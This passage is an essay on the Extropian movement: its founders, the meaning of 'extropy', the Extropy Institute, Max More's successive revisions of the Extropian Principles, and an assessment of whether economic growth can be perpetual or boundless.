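# The Extropian Principles: perpetual progress, boundless expansion and the place of persons

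## Who were the Extropians, and what did they mean by extropy?

Extropianism is a transhumanist philosophy that a small, mostly Californian group of programmers, writers and philosophy students began developing in 1988. The Extropians held that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits on human life, including ageing, death, the brain's fixed capacity and confinement to one planet. Most also wanted to be rid of the state's authority. The philosopher Max More set out their shared values in the Extropian Principles, a short document that he revised until 2003. Several people who argued on the group's email list later shaped the debate about superhuman artificial intelligence.

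### The founders and their word

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), a profile of More and his circle for the British newspaper *The Observer*, describes a boy who read X-Men comics and sketched rocket boots, and later took up science fiction, anarchism, free-market economics and life extension. More told McClellan that these interests shared the theme of overcoming limits. In the mid-1980s, while studying at Oxford, More became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American organisation Alcor for cryonics, the preservation of a dead person at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. There, as the sociologist James Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he teamed up with another graduate student, Tom Bell. Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow,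 and O'Connor took the name More to remind himself always to improve. In 1988 they published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine whose early subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock".

Bell (1997), posting as T0Morrow in *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, dated his coinage of "extropy" to January 1988, when he was researching the interpretation of entropy in terms of information. In physics, entropy is a measure of disorder. It never falls in an isolated system, which is why a cup of coffee and the room around it end up at the same temperature, and why physicists have long discussed a "heat death" of the universe, after which nothing further can happen. Bell wanted a word for movement the other way, towards greater information, so he replaced "en" with "ex", which he glossed as "out of". He avoided the existing word "negentropy" because it had a narrow technical definition. He did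 not claim to be the first to join the two roots. People often credit More with the word, as *Reason* magazine's *Extropy Institute Closes* does, but More himself credited Bell.

The definition took longer to settle. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, January 1996) called extropy a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. By December, More had dropped "measure" because it implied a metric, and he had never intended extropy as a technical term. In *The current definition of "extropy"*, More (1996) called it a metaphor for the things Extropians value and defined it as the extent of those qualities in "a person" or "a culture". Three months later, More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997) attributed the qualities to "a system" and added order to the list. The Extropy Institute's website later settled on the intelligence,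 functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement of "a living or organizational system". These are small edits to something close to a slogan, so it would be rash to read a doctrine into them. But the choice of noun bears on what an Extropian was supposed to want more of, since a market or a machine is a system but not a person.

Extropy is also not simply the opposite of entropy. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* gives the example of the Sun, which burns its fuel in a thoroughly entropic process, yet allowed life to evolve on Earth. More information can also be a hindrance if it is irrelevant to the task. The extropy of a city or a brain therefore can't be calculated.

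The philosophical term is unrelated to the statistical measure called extropy, which Lad, Sanfilippo and Agrò first set out in *Extropy: Complementary Dual of Entropy* (2011) and published in a journal in 2015. That measure is calculated from the probabilities that possible outcomes will not occur.

### Five terms

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Someone who wants a drug that would double a healthy memory, and thinks everybody should be free to take it, is reasoning as a transhumanist. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 for humanity transcending itself while "man" remained man, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). More gave the word its modern sense in 1990, in the magazine's sixth issue, by making a posthuman condition the goal. Extropianism is one of several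 varieties of transhumanism. The British philosopher David Pearce built another around the abolition of suffering. Bostrom (2000) wrote in a reply to the thread *Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ* that all extropians are transhumanists, but not all transhumanists are extropians.

A posthuman, in More's usage, is a person whose physical, intellectual and psychological capacities far exceed those of any present human. One example would be a woman born in 1970 who, at three hundred, has stopped ageing, can recall everything she has read and can adjust her temper at will. The Institute did not expect such people to be perfect. It wrote in its FAQ that they would have a greater potential for good or bad than humans, much as humans have a greater potential than other primates.

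Uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer or another body. Bostrom describes three steps. A machine scans a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice under a microscope. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer runs the result, which, if all goes well, has the memories and personality of the original. One of the men McClellan met, who called himself Jay Prime Positive, had already made plans for uploading. He expected to spend most of his time in "dataspace" and to keep several copies of himself and several bodies, at least one of them female. Transhumanists have never agreed on whether the person on the computer would be the same person who was scanned.

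A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task. A machine that outdid the best physicists, engineers, novelists and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a program that only plays chess does not. Members of the Extropians list also called such minds "Powers". Unlike a posthuman, a superintelligence need not have started out as a human. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

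The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the future. If a century of research took place in a single year, forecasting a year ahead would be as hard as it was for a Victorian to forecast the 1990s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Extropians disagreed about this, and in his 1996 text More attributes the expectation only to "some of us".

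### What they read

More attached a reading list to version 2.6 and warned that listing a book did not imply that it and the Principles fully agreed. He chose the first ten titles to show newcomers many parts of the worldview, and five of them cover much of it.

The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* that human ingenuity is the resource that matters, because shortages raise prices and high prices lead people to look for substitutes. The Extropians took from him the belief that growth does not need to be restrained. Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* gave them a moral model, the rational individual who lives by his own judgment and refuses to rule or be ruled. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build things atom by atom. The Extropians saw in these machines a way to achieve much of what they hoped for, including repairing aged cells,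 reviving frozen patients and making space travel affordable.

The Extropians learned from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that intricate design can arise without a designer. They also took from it the idea of memes, pieces of culture that copy themselves from mind to mind roughly as genes do from body to body. *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, gave them an account of uploading and a picture of intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. Moravec's book reached the group early. Reboil's index of *Extropy* lists a review of it in the second issue, under the name Max T. O'Connor.

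Friedrich Hayek's influence is plain, though he is missing from More's top ten. Hayek held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that prices combine it better than any planner could. More makes the same argument in the Principles under the heading of spontaneous order, meaning order that arises from many independent choices without a central plan. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, traces that principle to Hayek and Rand, and a list member recalled in *Call To Libertarians* that several early participants in Silicon Valley had read Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit*. The closest book in More's top ten was David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which goes further than Hayek did by arguing for a society with no state.

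When More drafted a new version of his reading list in October 1997, he asked for help because he had found no good book on artificial intelligence. More (1997), in *Extropian Principles reading list*, judged *The Society of Mind*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, unsuitable and wanted something broader and easier to read.

### The Institute and its members

More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute to publish the magazine, run conferences and put like-minded people in touch. The Institute's own closing letter dates its founding to 1990, while Bostrom and Hughes both give 1992. The magazine had run to seventeen issues by 1996 and, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Extropian Creed*, had several thousand subscribers. The Institute was much smaller. In March 1995 McClellan reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the email list. Its headquarters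 was an upstairs room in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and More admitted that the Institute was only just scraping by.

McClellan spent a Sunday with some of them in a flat in Culver City, where they discussed a book, courses in future studies and a cable news programme that would report newly discovered genes and faster chips instead of disasters. They had T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with hands reaching for the ceiling, and they said "de-animated" instead of "died". Many had come to the group through cryonics. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for *Star Trek*, had signed up to be frozen after a car crash. Romana Machado tested software at Apple, had released a free program for hiding messages inside other data, and shared a house with two other Extropians to "increase each other's productivity". To fight entropy, she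 advised looking after your mind and body, planning your finances, learning to defend yourself and getting a cryonics contract.

The Extropians' politics were also distinctive. To deal with pollution, More proposed making the oceans and the air private property, so that nobody could pollute them for free. When pressed on whether the future he imagined was for the rich, he said its benefits would spread to everyone over the long run.

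*The Observer* introduced all this as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", and McClellan compared the planned news channel to Soviet bulletins on tractor production. By the end he was less dismissive. He felt drawn in by More's calm arguments and remarked that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. The *Ottawa Citizen* printed a shortened version, McClellan's *Up, up and away* (1995), six days later. Both versions give the impression of a single reporter, who liked colourful details. The list archives show a drier side of the movement, with long exchanges about definitions and books.

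Most of the thinking happened in those exchanges. The Extropians list opened in 1991. In May 1998 More announced that it would split into a members' list for people who already shared the basic values and an open list for "Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike" (More 1998, *Extropians list to become two lists*). Five of the participants matter for what follows.

- Robin Hanson was, in McClellan's judgment, the chief thinker in the magazine. He proposed markets in which people would bet on scientific and other ideas, and worked out what might happen to society if uploading succeeded.
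- Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, where the national transhumanist association had itself begun as a mailing list, as Sandberg (1999) explained in *History of ExI and Foresight?*.
- Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, partly to give transhumanism more academic respectability.
- Hal Finney, a programmer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, wrote two articles for *Extropy*.
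- Eliezer Yudkowsky was answered by Sandberg in that 1999 thread. Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, had asked how the Extropy Institute came to be founded, funded and incorporated, and the next year he co-founded an institute of his own, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

The Institute also held five conferences, named Extro, between 1994 and 2001. Machine intelligence was a topic from the start. Moravec gave the keynote, "The Age of Robots", at the first conference in Sunnyvale, and Minsky gave the keynote at the second in Santa Monica a year later. Drexler gave the keynote at the third, in San Jose in 1997, which included a panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a Singularity. The fourth, in Berkeley in 1999, focused on life extension and genetic engineering. The Institute's programme for the last, in San Jose in June 2001, lists the inventor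 Ray Kurzweil as keynote speaker and a panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky and Sandberg among the speakers.

The Institute closed in 2006. Natasha Vita-More, an artist married to More and by then the Institute's president, told members in *Extropy Institute's Future* (2006) that the board had voted unanimously to close it because its mission was "essentially completed". The claim is fair judged by the goals she listed, which were to develop a philosophy, encourage debate and build a culture of activists, although nobody had yet stopped ageing or permanently left Earth. The board wanted the next effort to go into the proactionary principle, More's rule that any limit on a new technology must be weighed against the benefits that would be lost.

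## What do the Extropian Principles say, and how were they revised?

Version 2.6 of the Principles, which More posted to the Extropians list in July 1996 because many newer subscribers might never have read it, names five principles, summarizes each in one to three sentences, and then explains them over several pages. The initials of the names spell BEST DO IT SO. More wrote that the Principles would continue to evolve and could not replace independent thinking. Between 1992 and 2003, he softened or withdrew many of the phrases that had made the early versions memorable.

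### The five principles of 1996

Boundless Expansion is the broadest principle. Extropians were to seek more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and a future in space. More presented this as the next stage in a progression from mindless matter to simple chemical responses, instinct, learning and then human concepts, after which development sped up. Extropians wanted that acceleration to continue. The principle rules out accepting a limit merely because it is natural, which More called absurd in the case of the human lifespan. It also rules out deliberately restraining economic growth. He argued that prices would lead people to conserve resources and find substitutes, space would supply more energy and materials, and people who expected to live for centuries would manage their surroundings more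 wisely. He did not address whether physics allows growth without limit, remarking only that the unknown would yield to "the ingenious mind".

Self-Transformation applies the same demand to one's own life. Extropians were to keep re-examining their beliefs and habits, follow research into new ways of changing themselves, and try some of them. More listed methods that were already available, including meditation, visualisation, drugs that act on the brain, and General Semantics, a discipline from the 1930s that trains people not to confuse words with things. He also expected direct links between brains and computers soon. Among ways of conquering death, he mentioned biostasis, which includes cryonics, as a stopgap and uploading as a long-term possibility. The work never ends, since anyone who looks hard enough can picture a better self, but More added that people should affirm their present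 worth while they try to improve on it.

This heading also covers most of More's ethics. An Extropian should not blame others for the results of a free choice, or hold a belief out of blind faith or conformity. More objected to governments deciding for everyone whether a drug or device is safe enough for people to try on themselves. He rejected coercion, whether for the "good of the whole" or for a person's own protection, because he thought people who do not bear the consequences of their choices lose the habit of responsibility.

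Dynamic Optimism is more a rule about conduct than a forecast. It excludes both gloom and faith that things will turn out well. More reasoned that someone who trusts God, the state or visiting extraterrestrials to deliver a better future has no reason to work for one. So an Extropian should look for solutions, take the initiative and learn from mistakes without wallowing in them. But More also forecast continuing progress, based on rising living standards and the number of scientists. He claimed that more people were then working on ageing, computers and nanotechnology than in all of history. The number of researchers is evidence of effort, but it does not show that the effort will succeed.

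The principle of Intelligent Technology is that people should use science to overcome the limits imposed by biology, culture and environment, and should prefer it to mysticism. More listed fourteen technologies that he expected to speed up the transformation, with artificial intelligence ninth, between swift electronic communications and neuroscience. He expected humans to evolve alongside their machines and eventually merge with them. The principle rules out timidity and any return to a simpler way of life, but it allows caution. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but two sentences later he favoured "surging ahead", and he gave no method for deciding when to do which.

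Spontaneous Order is the political principle. More saw self-organising order in evolution, ecosystems, brains and markets, though he accepted that planned order also has its place. He opposed control of a society by experts, for Hayek's reasons. The principle rules out unquestioning obedience to leaders, rigid hierarchy and imposed authority. More also made the strong historical claim that society is evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which many independent agents share power and coordinate through the market. Under this principle, people should let others live as they choose, control their own inherited impulses, and study subjects such as game theory that show the benefits of cooperating.

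More ended version 2.6 by describing the people these habits were supposed to produce. Those who had absorbed the values would be transhuman. They would become posthuman once technology let them rebuild their bodies and brains, and would then "both embody extropy and generate more". He did not say whether extropy was meant to benefit posthumans or whether they existed to generate it.

### From "infinite existence" to "healthy directions"

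When list members wanted to compare the Principles with earlier versions, Harvey Newstrom could find nothing older than 1992, but an earlier set did exist. In August 1996, Hal Finney was reading old list messages and noticed that the 1991 Principles did not include Intelligent Technology or Spontaneous Order. They had Cooperative Diversity, which he took as an attempt at the same idea as Spontaneous Order. He thought it was perhaps a better name, since in a sense governments arise spontaneously too. Max More replied that a spontaneous process can produce something hostile to spontaneous order. Property rights and price signals create order in a market, he argued, and he could not see an equivalent in the brutality and accident that led to powerful governments.

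By August 1992 the first principle was called Boundless Expansion, and it kept that name until 1998 while its wording changed. The table compares the short statement in *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (More, 1992) with the statements in version 2.6, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) and *Principles of Extropy*, version 3.11 (More, 2003).

| | 2.01 (1992) | 2.6 (1996) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
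|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Boundless Expansion | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Seek more | intelligence, wisdom, "personal power" | intelligence, wisdom, "effectiveness" | as in 2.6 | as in 2.6 |
| Lifespan | "unlimited" | "unlimited" | "indefinite" | "open-ended" |
| Remove limits that are | natural, social, biological, psychological | political, cultural, biological, psychological | as in 2.6 | as in 2.6 |
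| Limits to what | self-actualization and self-realization | as in 2.01 | as in 2.01 | "continuing development" |
| Closing words | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | as in 2.6 | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |

The short text of version 2.5, which Newstrom dated to 1993 and Elaine Walker (2000) reposted in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, already has "effectiveness" in place of "personal power" and "advancing without end" in place of "infinite existence". Both replacements are more modest. Power can mean power over other people, which conflicts with the movement's wish neither to rule nor to be ruled, whereas effectiveness is only the ability to do what one sets out to do. "Infinite existence" is an outcome that nobody could ever confirm they had reached, while "advancing without end" describes a direction.

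The words for lifespan changed in the same way. An "unlimited" lifespan suggests that a person cannot die. Someone with an "indefinite" lifespan has no fixed maximum age but could still die in an accident, and "open-ended" means much the same. In 1998, More also replaced "immortality" with "indefinite life spans" in the section on technology.

More's confidence about space also declined. In 1996 he wrote that the future "will bring a graduation from Earth". In 1998 he expected life to spread beyond the Earth, and in 2003 he called this "likely". By then the short statement no longer mentioned the universe. He had also added the word "healthy", the first sign in that statement that some growth might be unwelcome, but he did not say who or what has to be healthy.

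### Why Boundless Expansion lost its name

The 1998 revision changed the principle less than its new name suggests. In the short statement, More altered only one word, "unlimited", between versions 2.6 and 3.0. He revised the longer explanation more heavily, removing the ambition to "master reality" and the attack on environmentalists who foresee catastrophe, and now wrote of steering between complacency and recklessness.

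More had been considering other names for Boundless Expansion since 1996. That August Tom Bell proposed "limitless improvement", which would have made the principles' initials spell SO LIBIDO. More liked "limitless", partly because people kept misremembering the old name as "boundless optimism", but he was wary of a mnemonic about something "hardly central to the principles". Another member, Eric Watt Forste, was also wary, because people on other forums already accused extropians of being sex maniacs. More added that they were also accused of hating sex. Forste preferred "unlimited progress" for its frankness and its link to classical liberalism. He disliked "boundless evolution" because biologists use "evolution" without implying that anything gets better. More agreed about "evolution", said he preferred "improvement", and promised to consider "progress". At that stage he was thinking of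 having fewer principles, with Self-Transformation merged into the first.

More explained the eventual choice of Perpetual Progress in October 2000, when members complained about it. He wrote that Boundless Expansion had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake" and suggested paving over the universe, while Perpetual Progress focused more clearly on improvement. In an earlier message, which E. Shaun Russell quoted that June, More had also worried that "expansion" might sound imperialist. He was still undecided when he wrote it. He conceded that "expansion" conveyed better than "progress" that people can advance along many different paths, and he asked for suggestions. Russell offered "Progressive Diversity".

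More was explaining how the name sounded. He did not say that he had once wanted growth for its own sake and had changed his mind. Dan Fabulich, who had commented on the drafts of version 3.0, went further and wrote that nobody on the list had ever endorsed the idea that bigger is better. The rest of the thread makes that hard to accept in full. Mike Lorrey joked that he wanted to pilot a Vogon Constructor Ship, a reference to the aliens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who demolish the Earth to make way for a bypass. He then argued seriously that members talked constantly about engineering on an astronomical scale, and that one of them, Robert Bradbury, wanted to take the universe apart atom by atom and rebuild it. Lorrey concluded that they were already universe pavers and should be discussing what to pave, not whether to pave.

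### Was the first principle needed?

In June 2000, a member who signed as Emlyn had raised a different objection to the new name, thinking that "perpetual progress" sounded like modernism and described a straight line from the present to a "Glorious Posthuman future". More replied that he meant the opposite, a process of continual improvement with no final state, and asked whether anyone else had misunderstood.

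Emlyn (2000), in *Extropian principles, let's have a look*, went through the short statement clause by clause to show that most of it was redundant. Self-Transformation and Intelligent Technology already covered the search for more intelligence and wisdom. Intelligent Technology also covered lifespan and biological limits, while Open Society covered political limits. Emlyn argued that principles should overlap as little as possible and that this one added little except a dogmatic tone. Emlyn wanted to keep only the last sentence, about expanding into the universe, because it was "fantastic". To remove the dogma, Emlyn suggested referring to constraints on "self-actualisation and self-realization" rather than on progress.

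In his reply, More called the principle "Perpetual Improvement" and agreed that it overlapped with the others. He described it as a "metaprinciple" from which some of them could be derived, though not completely. But he refused to replace progress with self-actualisation. He argued that a person could actualise a self who is excellent at vicious destruction, or one who is completely lazy and lives off others, while "progress" at least rules out some possibilities.

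Emlyn called this an excellent point but saw a remaining problem. A word such as "progress" implies a direction, but it oversimplifies and carries a history. Emlyn had in mind theorists who ranked nations as more or less developed, which made the enrichment of some countries at the expense of others look like a step forward for all. Words such as "change" and "self-actualisation" avoid that problem, but they imply no fixed direction and so can mean anything, including things nobody wants. Emlyn had no solution. The 2003 wording looks like More's attempt at one. He dropped self-actualisation, as his own argument required, and wrote of "healthy directions" in the plural, which allows for many paths while excluding bad ones. This is a modest success, since the whole difficulty is now deciding what counts as "healthy".

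Emlyn wanted principles with sharp boundaries, but More thought of them as fuzzy sets, some more central than others, and considered drawing a diagram of the links between them. In October he wrote that they arose from a network of ideas and not from an ultimate value, and that he saw them as "more like attractors than axioms". An axiom is a starting point from which other statements follow. An attractor is a state towards which a dynamic system tends from many starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. On this view, people with quite different convictions could end up near the Principles. The drawback is that when two principles conflict, there is no higher value to settle the matter. More's flat rejection of coercion comes closest to a fixed rule.

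### Optimism, markets and two new principles

The other changes came during two months of argument in the autumn of 1998. More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, announced a first draft on 4 September. It had seven principles instead of five and a style that he hoped would feel "more sober" without losing all of its original spirit. Fabulich joked the same day that the acronym would have to be BIST DO IT SO SORT. The letters fit Boundless Improvement, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order, Self-Ownership and Rational Thinking. More gave up the acronym with regret. By the end of October, four of those seven names had been changed or dropped.

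Dynamic Optimism became Practical Optimism because people misunderstood the old name, though the principle's content barely changed. Fabulich complained that he constantly had to explain the term and suggested "Critical Optimism". At first More defended "dynamic" as the opposite of "passive", since the principle was not about sitting back and waiting, but two days later asked what people thought of "Practical Optimism". Curt Adams later said the old name had reminded him of salesmen at companies he had worked for, who raced from one great solution to the next and never checked whether any of them did any good. Lorrey thought the new name was worse, because people who say "let's get practical" are usually trying to make a visionary look like a crank.

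The decision about Spontaneous Order was more important, and More changed his mind about it within a month. The September draft supported markets more openly than version 2.6 had. Fabulich objected that capitalism was a great idea but might not be the best one, and that a principle should not depend on it. More replied on 10 September that support for markets clearly set Extropianism apart from other kinds of transhumanism, and that he would not want to lose that distinction. On 12 September he was still defending his position. He wrote that he meant markets in a very open sense, which might do without money, banks or corporations, and that he would revise the Principles if a centralised system ever proved better.

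Another member, J. Maxwell Legg, had been arguing for an economy that would use a decentralised network of computers in place of money. On 11 October More told him that such a system would be perfectly compatible with the Principles if anyone could make it work. Although More still believed that markets were usually the best way to organise things, he no longer wanted to make that belief essential. He did want to exclude any authoritarian system that forbids experiment, and gave "Stalinist transhumanism" as an example. He dropped the principle of Spontaneous Order and began work on a new one, Open Society. Ten days later he posted a nearly final text that included it. When someone complained that the phrase "economic growth" still assumed capitalism, More replied that it meant only an increase in an economy's total output, and that the text no longer mentioned the price system.

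More's ideal of an Open Society includes free speech, freedom to experiment, the rule of law and dispersed power. It shares its name with a book by the philosopher Karl Popper that More added to the reading list. In version 3.0 More allowed for many kinds of social order, including communities with strict internal rules, as long as people join by consent and remain free to leave. He excluded theocracies and authoritarian and totalitarian states. He no longer included democracy among the things that humanity is leaving behind. He wanted reform to proceed one institution at a time, because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences.

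Some libertarian members felt that More had abandoned them. Dick Gray wrote that he had always taken extropians to be explicitly libertarian transhumanists, and that More had disavowed this, to his "surprise and chagrin". More (1998) answered in December that assent to the Principles defines an Extropian. He said that many might conclude that an open society has to be libertarian, but that he would feel silly telling someone they could not be an Extropian because they thought a particular problem needed government action. He also asked where a test of libertarianism would stop, since libertarians disagree about whether there should be a state. In March 1999 J. F. Virey, who favoured a minimal state, complained that extropianism "has been betrayed" by admitting people who wanted research subsidies and compulsory genetic engineering. More replied that Virey had probably misread a passage about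 other transhumanists, and that forcing genetic engineering on anyone would conflict with Self-Direction.

Fabulich, who had helped to loosen the tie to capitalism, noticed that another idea had been lost, because Open Society concerns how people should treat one another. He thought that a capacity for self-organisation was one of the marks of intelligence, so systems that have it are interesting and important in themselves, though he did not want to give them all rights. He also believed that anything that functions like a brain is conscious, including, in principle, a crowd of people who each play the part of a neuron.

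The principle of Self-Direction was originally called Self-Ownership. More meant "ownership" in a psychological sense, as when a therapist tells a client to own their emotions, but he looked for another word after Fabulich pointed out that ownership is a political idea. Under this principle, people should be clear about their purposes, choose among their competing desires, and respect the purposes of others. Under Rational Thinking, they should treat every belief as open to challenge. More did not want this to be taken as contempt for feeling, so he described emotions and intuitions as unconscious information processing, useful but of uncertain accuracy.

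Much of the wording of Self-Direction and Rational Thinking was old. More moved the paragraphs on coercion and responsibility from Self-Transformation to Self-Direction, and he moved the praise of reason and intellectual independence to Rational Thinking. The newest passage, in Self-Direction, calls benevolence a virtue and defines it as a disposition to be helpful, not as an obligation to sacrifice one's own interests.

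Version 2.6 includes biostasis and uploading under Self-Transformation, and the Singularity under Dynamic Optimism. All three are missing from the text of the principles in version 3.0. This fits Max More's new introduction, in which he wrote that the document deliberately did not specify "particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions".

Walker discovered version 3.0 two years later, after some time away from the movement, and was dismayed that Boundless Expansion, Dynamic Optimism and Spontaneous Order, which she had been chanting for years, were all gone. She thought the new version sounded "politically correct", found the extra principles redundant and boring, and felt that "emotional and psychological refinement" made the Extropians sound like a brainwashing cult. Her life's aim was to get into space, and she did not believe that practical optimism would get anyone there. Adams defended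 the new version. He admitted that version 2.5 was zippier, but he had often wondered whether he would really mean what it committed him to. In *Rational Optimism?*, Fabulich (2000) granted that many members had been lukewarm about Rational Thinking and proposed merging it with Practical Optimism. More denied that political correctness had played a part, and found the suggestion annoying because it contradicted his entire life. He wrote that he too missed the five principles and the acronym, but thought version 3.0 was better overall.

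### Extropy, from a measure to a symbol

The definition of extropy at the head of the document also changed. This began two days after More posted version 2.6, when list member Lyle Burkhead asked what units extropy has if it is a measure. More conceded that "measure" might be the wrong word. An earlier definition had described extropy as "the process of increasing" the listed qualities, until someone objected, presumably because extropy should be the thing that increases rather than the increase itself. More now proposed defining it as the extent of those qualities in a person or a culture, and he shortened the list.

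Burkhead also asked why anybody should want more of everything on the list. In his answers, More dropped "experience" as too vague, because the point of having more of it was to become wiser and more effective. "Energy" had mainly meant personal energy, so "vitality" could cover it. He changed "growth" to "personal growth" to make clear that it was about people. Diversity applied to societies, where he thought competing ideas were healthy because they expose each other to criticism.

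Most of this disappeared again in version 3.0, where More attributed extropy to a system and left diversity, opportunity and growth of any kind off the list. In version 3.11 he narrowed order to "functional order", which excludes order that does nothing, such as that of a crystal. He also removed information and added "drive" to the capacity for improvement. A new note described extropy not as "a real entity or force, but only as a metaphor" for whatever contributes to human flourishing. He needed the note because he had rewritten the whole document with extropy as the subject of its sentences, so that extropy now "seeks", "sees" and "affirms". The Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, a later web page, calls extropy "a symbol for continued progress".

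Until 1998, the sentences in the principles began with "Extropians" or "we" and described what members of a movement believed. The 2003 version deliberately replaced the definitions of "Extropians" and "Extropianism" with one of "extropic", an adjective for actions, qualities and outcomes. Max More explained that "we" now meant anyone who agreed with what they were reading.

The 2003 version is milder in both grammar and tone. In the 1996 and 1998 versions, when others say that enough is enough, Extropians reply "Forward! Upward! Outward!" In 2003, practical optimists reply "let's try again with a fresh approach". The 2003 version also limits the ban on coercion to protecting "mature, sound minds", with an exception for self-protection. It drops artificial intelligence and migration into space from the list of technologies that would speed up the transformation, but keeps intelligent agents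 and artificial life.

In 1998 More told the list that assent to the Principles made someone an Extropian. In 2003 he wrote that readers could reject, modify or affirm each principle separately, and he accepted that this approach made the document somewhat less emotionally powerful. In 2000 he had been collecting notes for a version 4.0 that would be both briefer and fuller, but the 2003 text was version 3.11.

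## Can progress be perpetual and expansion boundless?

The names "Boundless Expansion" and "Perpetual Progress" conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that people should question every limit before accepting it. A stronger claim is that growth has no known upper bound, and the strongest is that growth can continue forever. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two, because questioning every limit may show that some, such as the speed of light, are real. The second claim also doesn't imply the third, since growth may have a limit that no one has found.

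In version 2.6, More states the mild claim outright when he writes that there are "no limits unquestionable". He comes close to the bolder claim when he hopes to master reality "up to and beyond any currently foreseeable limits". The claim about endless progress appears in the phrase "advancing without end", but that phrase is in a list of things Extropians seek, and people can seek what they don't expect to reach. More's plainest prediction is the economic one that market prices prevent "any need for a brake on growth and progress", and he puts no time limit on this.

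"Perpetual" and "boundless" also mean different things. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and each year covers half the remaining distance to 2, reaching 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. It grows perpetually but never reaches 2. More therefore moved to a weaker claim when he changed the name in 1998, though that wasn't his stated reason. Boundless growth can also be very slow. A quantity that gains one unit a year eventually passes any number, while its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Much of the dispute is about whether "growth" means a fixed percentage every year.

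### Simon's answer to scarcity

The economic case rests on Julian Simon's argument that a shortage raises prices, which leads people to find ways to relieve it. A higher price for copper rewards miners for finding new ore and working poorer ore, manufacturers for using less and recycling more, and inventors for finding a substitute. Telephone companies, for example, want a way to carry calls, and glass fibre does that better than copper wire.

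Simon went further, arguing that it is more accurate to treat natural resources as infinite than as finite. According to Econlib's biography, he compared a finite resource to a line between two fixed points, and objected that the edge of the Earth can't be the second point because people may one day use materials from beyond it. But the line may still end somewhere farther out, so he showed at most that nobody knows where the limit is. He made an exception for energy, the one resource he did not think people could grow or replace, though he expected no trouble in supplying it.

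More (2024), in *Limits of Limits to Growth*, applied Simon's reasoning to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book whose computer model showed industrial society collapsing before 2100. Dennis Meadows, who led the project, estimated that the world would run out of aluminium, the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, in 49 years, or by 2021. Meadows had counted only known reserves of high-grade ore, and reserves are only what companies have so far found worth locating. More also objected that the model let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially but let technology improve, if at all, only in separate steps, so technology was bound to fall behind. Two mathematicians found that changing three of the model's parameters by 10% each in 1975 eliminated the predicted population collapse.

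More is convincing about metals, but his argument is weaker where nobody pays a price. A factory that buys copper has a reason to use less of it, while one that releases carbon dioxide often has no reason to release less. More complains that a 2020 update of the model counts carbon dioxide as pollution without explaining how a market would limit it. One of his readers raised a related difficulty, that the increase in harvests since Malthus depends on fertiliser made from natural gas. This difficulty concerns energy, which Simon himself treated as an exception.

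More's September 2024 essay, *Peak Stuff: The Dematerialization of the Economy*, disputes the common belief that a growing economy must use more and more resources. The best-known evidence for dematerialisation comes from the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel, who with colleagues studied the use of 100 commodities in the United States from 1900 to 2010. Reason reported that they found Americans' total use of 36 had peaked. Use of another 53 had peaked relative to the size of the economy but was not yet falling in absolute terms. These are national figures, and a country can use less steel at home by importing more cars. Still, the 36 peaks show that an economy can grow without using more of every material.

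They don't show that the two can move apart indefinitely. Giorgos Kallis, an ecological economist who opposed Simon's followers in a debate for Cato Unbound, thought it weird to expect compound growth at all, since growth of 3% a year would make the world economy ten times bigger by the end of this century and then continue. Marian Tupy, one of his opponents, was still defending Simon's side against Malthus in a lecture on infinite resources (Tupy 2026). Tupy has the better record on the scale of a century, but the arithmetic supports Kallis over thousands of years.

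### Eight thousand years at 2%

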